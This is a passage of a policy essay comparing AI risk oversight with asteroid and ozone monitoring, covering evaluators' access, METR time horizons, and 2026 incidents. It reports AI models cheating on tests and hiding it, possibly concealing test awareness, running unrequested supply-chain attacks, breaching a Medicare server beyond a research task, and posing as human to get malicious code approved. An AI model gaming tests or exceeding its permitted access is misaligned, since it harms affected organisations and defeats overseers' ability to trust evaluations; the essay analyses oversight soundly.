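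On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, and to alert each other to serious incidents through a direct channel. Shared tests could bring the two governments' estimates of the danger closer together, and prompt warnings could prevent one of them from mistaking an accident for an attack. Neither measure would limit how fast anybody builds AI or let either government know whether the other was holding back.

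The alert channel is far less developed than the one for asteroids. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Astronomers in the warning network know that a 1 percent chance of impact requires a notice, but an official in Washington or Beijing would have to decide which AI incidents to reveal to a rival. Disclosing some incidents might expose a military secret or embarrass an important company.

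Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. In its own account, China called for keeping AI under human control but, as Centrum.cz points out, named no limits on military systems. Neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

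The idea builds on a similar promise about nuclear weapons that Presidents Biden and Xi made in November 2024. Both governments probably want humans to make such decisions anyway, so the agreement requires little of them. It could still be useful if it reassures each side that the other won't let a machine control its weapons.

Trump's position is unclear. In the week of the summit he told Fox News that he and Xi both favoured safety rules and planned to work together on "reasonable" ones, according to Nieuws.nl's *Trump zegt dat Xi en hij streven naar gematigde AI-regels*. He had also called AI "almost completely good", which suggests he would put the danger in the payoff tables closer to 2 than to 6.

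Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December. *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), an article on a German investment site, lists AI regulation among the expected topics, alongside trade and Taiwan. Even if the two leaders don't agree to slow down, they could make the alert channel more useful by defining what counts as a serious incident.

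## Can outsiders measure AI risk as they measure asteroids and carbon dioxide?

Nobody needs permission to observe an asteroid or measure the carbon dioxide in the air, so even an oil company that attacked climate scientists couldn't stop them from taking measurements. Observatories around the world send asteroid positions to the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which publishes them so that anyone can calculate an orbit. NOAA and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography keep separate carbon dioxide records at Mauna Loa and can check each other's results.

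AI companies can restrict access to their models, so *third-party evaluation* (the testing of an AI system by people who do not work for its developer) usually begins with a request to the developer for access.

### What an evaluator needs

Anyone can pay to test a model that is on sale. But developers add safeguards that block dangerous requests, so a customer may learn how well the safeguards work but little about what the model could do without them. Customers also usually can't see the model's full chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, which evaluators check for signs of deception. Only the developer can remove the safeguards or show the full reasoning, unless it has released the model for anyone to download.

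An evaluator needs access to a model before its release to find dangers before the public is exposed to them. METR (2026) had this access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, including a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. It published its results on 26 June, about two weeks before OpenAI published its own safety report.

Tests before release miss what happens inside the company, where a model can do damage even if it is never released. To study what happens there, an evaluator needs employees who are free to answer questions and records of what the company's AI agents did. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that biosecurity rules cover internal research whether or not it leads to a public release. AI developers mostly decide for themselves how much of their internal work outsiders may see.

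AI companies often control publication too. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR got better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of several companies. The companies could not veto the report, but they could redact their own information or leave the study unannounced. Readers therefore can't know whether a company with embarrassing results dropped out.

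AI companies have secrets worth protecting. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that they worry evaluators could carry valuable information to a rival. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

Unlike astronomers tracking asteroids, an evaluator who relies on a company's goodwill has a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack, Reuters reports, but they needed six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said the risk of discouraging other developers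 from inviting evaluators had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

### What evaluators found in 2026

METR's best-known measurement is the *time horizon*, which compares AI models with human experts. METR pays experts to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. If t is the time an expert needs and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has the form:

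P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, and models usually finish much faster, so a model with a ten-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for ten hours.

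METR can only estimate h if its tasks include enough that the model fails. When a model completes nearly everything, METR can tell that h is large but not how large. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take an expert at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Just over three months later, the strongest models were already too capable for the larger set to measure reliably, and METR added a warning to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite."

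GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem by cheating. It exploited bugs in the tests, extracted hidden solutions and tried to conceal this, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR trusted neither figure and could not say how capable the model was, even though it had early access and could see the model's raw reasoning.

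METR (2026) detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported similar behaviour itself. But Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that another evaluator, Apollo Research, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in a test much less often than GPT-5.5 did. The model may recognise tests less often, or it may recognise them without mentioning them. In the second case, good behaviour in a test would be poor evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

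The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the institute ran it in a simulated network without the filters that block hacking requests. Without being asked, Astra completed a supply-chain attack against targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs. Such attacks reach victims through software they rely on. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

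This comparison is useful and worrying, but it doesn't measure how often Astra would attack a real network, because the public version has the filters and most users give it quite different work. To estimate that, the institute would need OpenAI's records of how Astra behaves in ordinary use.

### When the object and the yardstick both change

A molecule of carbon dioxide is the same today as it was in 1958. When laboratories adopted a more accurate calibration scale in 2021, they could convert the old readings to it, so the whole record stayed comparable. The correction was only about 0.2 parts per million at a concentration of 400 parts per million.

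METR has no such conversion formula. It originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. With the larger set of tasks, its estimate rose to more than three and a half hours, although GPT-5 had not changed. The only sure way to compare old and new models is to run both on the same tasks, but developers eventually withdraw old models. New models also complete nearly all of the old tasks, while old models fail nearly all of the harder ones that would replace them.

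The human times are uncertain as well. METR (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in them might lower the leading models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. From this source of error alone, a model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours could have a true horizon of 4. Estimates this rough can still show that AI has improved very quickly, since METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more within a year of GPT-5, but they are far too imprecise to enforce a limit of, say, 12 hours.

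Carbon dioxide also mixes through the atmosphere, so instruments on one mountain can reveal a trend for the whole planet. AI abilities are far more uneven across tasks. When METR's researchers applied the same method to tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, the horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. METR (2026) notes that one of the researchers estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

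The record also has gaps. METR needs at least one or two weeks to test a model, and it warns readers not to treat its list as complete. In May it had no figures for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3.

A longer record would still cover only part of the risk, because a time horizon measures a model's ability. The risk also depends on what the model tends to do, who uses it and how well the safeguards work.

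### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI gave an experimental agent a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The agent was supposed to use published statistics, but it found a way to run commands on a server that holds statistics for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model was for internal use only and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's products, so no outside evaluator could have bought access to it.

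Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from documents the government gave to parliament. The dates are in Australian time.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the Medicare server | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
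| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the server is vulnerable | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

OpenAI probably failed to notice the breach for the first 54 days. It found the breach in a review of billions of training and test runs, which it began only after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, OpenAI might have found the breach much later or not at all.

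The next 29 days are harder to excuse. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts". It then wrote to an address for public tips, which staff checked once a day. The Australian government took another nine days to tell the prime minister's office. Services Australia could also have spotted the intrusion on its own server, so OpenAI's silence doesn't explain the whole delay.

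OpenAI's account of the breach also changed. In its email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. In a later public statement, it said the agent had retrieved credentials. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime. Australian investigators could examine the server, but they depended on OpenAI for the agent's record of what it had done.

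Astronomers also waited about a month, until the odds of an impact were high enough, before warning about the asteroid 2024 YR4. But during that month any observatory could track the asteroid and do its own calculation. In the month after OpenAI documented the Medicare breach, the people who ran the server did not know they needed to repair it.

Six days after its email, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* explains that OpenAI puts cases involving a third party on a "Slow Track". Delaying publication is reasonable because a public report could lead attackers to a weakness before the victim has fixed it, but this does not justify a delay in telling the victim.

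Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October. He said the company would now notify affected organisations immediately and support compulsory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). California's existing reporting deadline probably would not have applied to a breach of this kind, because the state's definition of a serious incident centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks.

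### Who sets the threshold?

When Congress set its 90 percent target for asteroids, nobody knew how many there were to find. Astronomers can still estimate their progress by counting how often they find the same asteroid again. Suppose a new survey detects 200 asteroids of the right size and 80 of them are already in the catalogue. The catalogue is then about 80 ÷ 200 = 40 percent complete. Some asteroids are easier to see and so more likely to turn up twice, which means astronomers have to correct the estimate, but outside astronomers can check the correction.

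NASA missed the 2020 deadline, but it couldn't lower the target to 40 percent, so the public could see the shortfall.

AI developers write their own thresholds. OpenAI sets its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework, which lists dangerous capabilities and the precautions that each level requires. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treated the new models as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but judged that none had reached that level in AI self-improvement. Anthropic judged Claude Opus 5 against its own Responsible Scaling Policy in its *System Card* (2026). Outside evaluators may contribute evidence, but the company decides whether its model has crossed a threshold and what happens if it has.

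An AI company can also change the limits it set for itself. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the pledge and said it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy therefore doesn't commit Anthropic to pausing in a close race, when the old pledge would have mattered most. Anthropic could reply that no company can slow down on its own, but it didn't need anyone else's consent to change the policy.

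The same revision helped outsiders, because Anthropic began to publish regular reports on the risks of its models, and METR reviews parts of them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR notes that the risk report relies substantially on evidence that is not public. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see, which is better than relying on Anthropic's word alone.

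A legislature could not solve the problem just by copying the asteroid law, because an AI test can become useless within months, while an asteroid 140 metres wide would do as much damage today as in 2005. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers be able to revise their thresholds, or replace the measurements behind them, as the technology changes. A public body could make those revisions and give its reasons, without the conflict of interest of a company that wants to release a model.

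### Inspection by law and by invitation

The European Commission has had the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. Unlike METR, it doesn't depend on companies inviting it back. It can demand documents from a developer. If those are not enough, or if it suspects a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require access to the source code. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

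These powers have gaps. The act protects trade secrets, so the public may never read much of what an inspector finds. It also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. OpenAI's agent was in internal training and evaluation, but the Medicare server was real, so lawyers could argue over whether the exemption would apply if the same thing happened to a European health agency.

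Embedded evaluators can see internal work that the Commission might not, if the company agrees. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the company can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR can say publicly that it disagrees with the redactions. The evaluators can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

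Anthropic offers other evaluators less. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after the review.

These terms came after hard bargaining. Reuters' sources said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October, ten days before Anthropic announced METR's access. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. Evaluators had some leverage by then because both companies had publicly promised independence and more than 200 researchers had signed a letter setting out minimum conditions. If public attention fades, evaluators may find it harder to get such terms from the next company.

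The team's small size is another limitation. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. He sells security services, but the objection is sound. Six people can find real problems where they have time to look, but if they reported none elsewhere, that would be very little evidence that none existed. METR could probably afford to send more people, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August.

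The California report by Bommasani and colleagues, which Governor Newsom requested around the time he vetoed SB 1047, uses the oil industry's history to support outside assessment. It cites a 1968 report that the American Petroleum Institute commissioned from the Stanford Research Institute. The researchers warned of melting ice caps and rising seas, and thought that carbon dioxide levels could realistically rise 25 percent by 2000. The oil industry later emphasised uncertainty in public. Bommasani and colleagues argue that independent assessment of what oil companies knew could have given policymakers better evidence and rewarded firms that behaved responsibly.

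Such an assessment would probably not have changed climate policy much. Exxon might have found it harder to contradict its own scientists, but politicians already had forecasts and still failed to act. The argument is stronger for AI, where outsiders often have no other way to get the evidence.

The California report also recommends a safe harbour that would legally protect outsiders who test models in good faith. Of these remedies, this is the closest to an astronomer's freedom to point a telescope at the sky. It would help researchers who study models that the public can already use, but it would not have let outsiders find the agent that entered the Medicare server, because only OpenAI's employees knew the agent existed.

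## Do the methods that built planetary defense work for AI safety?

Astronomers knew how to search for dangerous asteroids long before they had the funding to do it properly. Planetary defense grew because frightening events led to laws, NASA eventually set up an office for it, and people interested in asteroids for other reasons helped fund the search. AI safety advocates have also had frightening events, government offices and powerful allies, but the results have been different.

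### Near misses

Dreier found that asteroid scares have often brought NASA new instructions from Congress but seldom new money. SpacePolicyOnline's *Planetary Decadal Embraces Planetary Defense, Endorses NEO Surveyor* credits the Chelyabinsk explosion with galvanising interest in the threat. It may well have done so, but greater interest doesn't necessarily bring more funding.

Even this limited success depended on events that were public and that nobody had a reason to hide, because nobody had caused them. Astronomers everywhere could see the marks the comet left on Jupiter, and drivers in Chelyabinsk filmed the meteor.

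AI incidents meet neither condition. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR. OpenAI said the agents retrieved the answers to their test from the site, The Indian Express reported. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own hacking tests and found three in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Reuters reported a fourth case in September. Google and Meta have each disclosed one escape from a test environment, according to TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*.

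Several of these accidents happened during safety work. TechRadar notes that Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models, was evaluating the agents in more than one case. The Indian Express reports that an agent in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute invented online identities and posed as a human to get approval for malicious code it had written for a live website. The attempt failed and the institute stopped the agent. Testing a model's hacking skills can cause the kind of accident the tests are meant to prevent, a risk astronomers don't face when they observe asteroids.

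Anthropic's first three cases occurred at a rate of about one per 47,000 tests. If every test had carried the same risk, an outside evaluator who ran 1,000 of them would have had a 2 percent chance of seeing a break-in. Anthropic blamed badly configured test environments, so the risk was not equal across tests. But the calculation gives an idea of how easily an outsider could miss such events unless the company searches its own records.

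### What the 2026 incidents changed

The companies reacted within weeks. Anthropic stopped the tests that had gone wrong. Later, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training and agreed to let outside evaluators into their offices. An asteroid near miss can't have this effect, because there is no activity that anyone could stop. But a company also has a reputation to protect. TechRadar quotes Bernard Montel of the security firm Tenable, who thinks calling the agents "rogue" is "a dangerous way of deflecting blame". By October no company had faced punishment for failing to contain its agents.

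Politicians have mostly proposed ways to investigate the next incident. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to study AI's risks, including how companies and agencies report AI-related hacks, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Its report is therefore due in early February 2027. More than two dozen House members have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen, Lau and colleagues report.

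A House bill called the ROOT CAUSE Act would create a permanent board to investigate major cyberattacks, including those linked to AI. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, the board could not issue or enforce rules, and nobody would face liability because of its findings. Engineers may speak more freely to the board because it couldn't punish them.

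Congress has not turned this concern into law. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that three senators from both parties were working on a safety bill in September, mainly because of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, according to people close to the talks. If they are right, one employee's warning influenced the senators more than the break-ins did. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted to postpone a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, but the House was on recess by late September.

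British ministers have found money more quickly. In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) reports that the budget also included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents.

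AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* mentions this money alongside the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, but the increase had other possible causes. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had shut down websites because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many sites use. The technology industry had also lobbied for a bigger institute. As with Chelyabinsk, it is easy to give the most dramatic event too much credit for a funding increase that also had other support.

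Public opinion is also hard to trace to the incidents. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 39 percent of Americans said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Chance alone could produce a change that small in a poll of 1,277 people. The poll is clearer evidence of the level of concern than of the trend, with 55 percent saying that slowing AI down would be good and 13 percent saying it would be bad. At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86 percent support for independent safety standards.

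*Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports another poll, in which 64 percent of respondents said AI was developing too fast. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans agreed, a gap of roughly 25 points. In the 2023 Pew poll, the gap was 7 points for monitoring asteroids and 39 for monitoring the climate. The questions were too different for an exact comparison, but AI seems to divide the parties more than asteroids do and less than the climate does.

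Voters had these worries along with others. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, so the concern for many of them may have been noise and electricity bills.

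AI safety advocates can copy, unchanged, the asteroid researchers' habit of having a plan ready before the next scare. David Morrison's team had designed a survey before the comet hit Jupiter. Similarly, a month before OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, a House committee had unanimously approved Jay Obernolte's bill to give the US government's AI testing centre a legal basis. Obernolte cited the attack at a hearing the day after OpenAI's admission, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports.

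Unlike astronomers, who could count on hearing about near misses, AI safety advocates need a law that makes companies report them. The British government plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover "serious incidents and near misses", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objecting that the plan had no timetable and that reporting might be compulsory only for the victims. The Medicare breach supports her second objection, because a victim can't report a break-in it doesn't know about.

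### An office inside government

NASA set up its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016 to find and track dangerous objects and plan a response, according to NASA OIG's *NASA's Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025), a report by the agency's inspector general. In 2014, NASA OIG had found that only one full-time employee oversaw the asteroid programme, including its research, budget and dealings with other countries. An office provides permanent staff to work on a distant danger, including someone whose job is to ask for money every year. However, the inspector general still thinks that a lack of staff and resources could make it harder for NASA to meet its long-term goals.

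The office could do its job because it needed no one's permission to look at asteroids and its parent agency gained nothing from making them seem harmless. The British and American AI safety institutes have neither advantage.

The British and American governments both dropped the word "safety" from their institutes' names in 2025. The British one became the AI Security Institute and turned towards cyberattacks, crime and weapons, with the defence ministry's research laboratory as a partner, according to Startups Magazine's *UK’s AI Security Institute to protect against AI risks to national security*. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In May 2026 the centre's parent agency also removed "safety" from the name of a related consortium of about 280 members, although the consortium kept teams on risks and testing (FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new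 name, scope and call for members*). The centre has since changed its name again, to CAISSI, to fit Trump's preference for "super intelligence".

What each institute has been able to do is more informative than its new name. The British institute still studies models that act against instructions, and has published the results of its own tests. The American centre stopped publishing its assessments of models in June 2026.

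| | NASA's planetary defense work | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent body | NASA | Science and technology ministry | Commerce Department |
| Annual funding | About $300 million | About £66 million | $10 million |
| How it gets evidence | Its own and other telescopes | Agreements with companies | Agreements with companies |
| Publishes results | Yes | Yes | Not since June 2026 |

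The British figure comes from Mint's *AI oversight*. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the ratio at almost six to one because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the American centre. It also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

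The centre has also struggled to keep a director. The White House removed Collin Burns in April, four days after he started, when officials realised he had worked for Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left about three months later, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Experience at a frontier AI developer creates a conflict of interest, but it is also one of the few ways to learn how these models work. A government that rules out people with that experience has far fewer candidates, and it already pays less than the companies do.

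More money would not give the centre any power over the companies. An executive order that Trump signed on 2 June lets developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that the order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

Yet the administration can stop a model when it wants to. In 2026 it used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and later allowed them back. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but that the findings apparently had little influence. The outcome depended on a struggle between White House staff, cabinet members and business leaders. Politicians could also ignore a warning from NASA's asteroid office, but they would find it harder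 to dispute an orbit that observatories in other countries had also calculated.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics worry that officials could soften its findings to suit the technology industry. Since the centre no longer publishes, outsiders would have trouble telling whether that had happened.

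The British institute is stronger, but it depends on foreign companies and their government for access to models. TechRadar reports that in September Trump asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give British testers their latest models until American laboratories had tested them. By 12 October, after the two governments had talked, the institute was testing models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

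A permanent office with its own budget is therefore still worth having, but for AI it also needs a legal right to examine models and publish what it finds, because funding alone would not oblige any company to give it access. Obernolte's bill would write the centre's existing work into law and raise its budget to $20 million a year, though he thinks it will eventually need about $100 million. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that he said in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass a different AI bill before the new Congress begins on 3 January, one that would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029.

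### Serving a patron

Planetary defense got its first large increases in funding by helping NASA's human spaceflight programme, and DART helped a laboratory that needed a project. These alliances did little damage to the science, because the spaceflight programme needed an accurate survey to find asteroids that astronauts could visit. In 2017 NASA gave up its plan to fetch an asteroid, but by then planetary defense had its own office, and it kept its budget.

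A funder is more likely to capture the researchers it supports when it prefers one answer to another. We can test for this by asking whether it would keep paying for research that embarrassed it.

The British government funds AI safety work as part of its industrial policy. The institute belongs to the ministry that promotes AI, and in 2025 it received £240 million (12 percent) of the £2 billion for the government's AI growth plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The trade association techUK had asked for more funding for the institute in a submission to the government, and its *Budget Bytes* (2026) called the 2026 increase "a welcome win". Companies sell more AI if customers trust it, so they have a reason to want a respected tester.

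The alliance would come under strain if the institute found a serious fault in a product from a company that ministers hoped would invest in Britain. The Treasury says its AI security package gives investors "confidence to build here", and such a finding would undermine that confidence. The institute shows little sign of capture so far. It has published awkward results about OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but both companies are American, and a British developer that had received government investment would be a harder test of its independence.

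In the United States, the most likely patrons are the armed forces and the intelligence agencies. Jay Clayton, who heads the Super Intelligence Force, is also the director of national intelligence. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, according to STL.News. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

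A security agency could also provide the authority that a standards office lacks. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced a bill in November that would make developers submit their most powerful models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. The agency would have 30 days to examine each model and could extend that by another 30, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations. MeriTalk reports that the NSA would look for capabilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

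Security agencies already worry about these dangers. A model that nobody can control is a different problem, even if some of the same abilities would make it worse. AI safety researchers who want the NSA's support may find it easier to get money for weapons tests than for research on why models deceive their users. The bill also lets a company release its model if the government misses the deadline, so understaffed reviewers would have little power in practice.

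### Who pays for outside research?

AI developers are the richest funders of AI safety research, and they also have the most to lose if it finds problems. They have good reasons to fund research that makes their models more reliable, but they face a conflict of interest when research could delay a profitable release.

OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the UK's new AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in credits to use their models, while the government is putting in £100 million. The credits will probably cost the companies less than £200 million to provide. The lab will look for biological threats and is not meant to judge the companies' models, so the conflict of interest is fairly small. The same gift to the AI Security Institute would be a much bigger problem, because its testers would depend on the goodwill of the companies they were testing.

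Foundations don't sell AI models, but they can fund both AI safety research and the coverage of it. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large philanthropic funder of AI safety work, is the main funder of Transformer, the publication that made the case for a stronger American centre. Transformer discloses this in its article, which also borrows an idea from one of the foundation's staff. Readers can allow for a disclosed connection, but if one foundation pays for much of a field's research and for the journalists who cover it, the foundation, researchers and journalists may all share the same blind spots without anyone putting pressure on them.

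Private donors can also move faster than Congress. METR's $71 million in commitments is roughly seven times the American centre's annual funding, although METR may spend the money over several years. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a nonprofit that studies technology and civil rights, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. Gottheimer answers that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace a government review. For instance, an official with a clearance could check whether a model's advice on building a weapon would work.

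AI safety has one advantage over planetary defense, in that its money comes from several independent sources. NASA-funded projects have found more than 98 percent of known near-Earth objects, according to Busiek, writing for the University of California. She quotes Amy Mainzer, who leads the NEO Surveyor mission, as saying that it takes decades to train a scientist like her. In 2025 the White House proposed deep cuts to NASA. Live Science's *US Representatives worry Trump's NASA budget plan will make it harder* reports that members of Congress worried the cuts would make it harder for the country to track dangerous asteroids. The asteroid programme escaped the cuts that time, but no other government was ready to take it over.

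If the American centre closed, the British institute and METR could continue much of its work, but they would still need the companies to give them access. In September, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). As long as that remains the policy, an American company that refuses an evaluator access risks bad publicity but not a federal penalty.

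## Which methods from fields with industrial opponents carry over to AI?

Campaigners on ozone, tobacco and climate change tried to turn one company against another and to force industries to open their files, which asteroid researchers have never had to do. They also needed scientific assessments that governments would trust, and replacements for harmful products that customers could afford. AI safety advocates could try all of these methods, but each worked under conditions that AI may not meet.

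### DuPont changes sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and more people get skin cancer.

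DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, reacted much as oil companies later did. According to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), the company helped pay for research, asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, and warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. It also promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment.

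Some buyers of CFCs acted first. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would remove CFCs from its spray cans, other companies followed, and the US government then banned most such uses. When the EPA proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped to organise an industry group to resist them. The threat of wider limits soon faded because scientists lowered their estimates of the damage and the Reagan administration disliked regulation, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

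In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which nobody had predicted. The following summer two DuPont scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly deplete the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tried. That September, DuPont called for an international limit on emissions. It still saw no immediate danger, but said that scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth. It thought substitutes could be on sale in about five years if somebody provided the incentives.

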